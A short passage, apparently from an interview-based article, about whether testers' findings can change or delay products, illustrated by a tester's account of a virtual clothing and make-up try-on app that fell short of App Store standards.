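Both charges therefore depend on whether a finding can change or delay a product. Another interviewee tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Its early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure. She said her team and the product director were always on opposing sides, but in this case neither of them decided whether the app was good enough to release.
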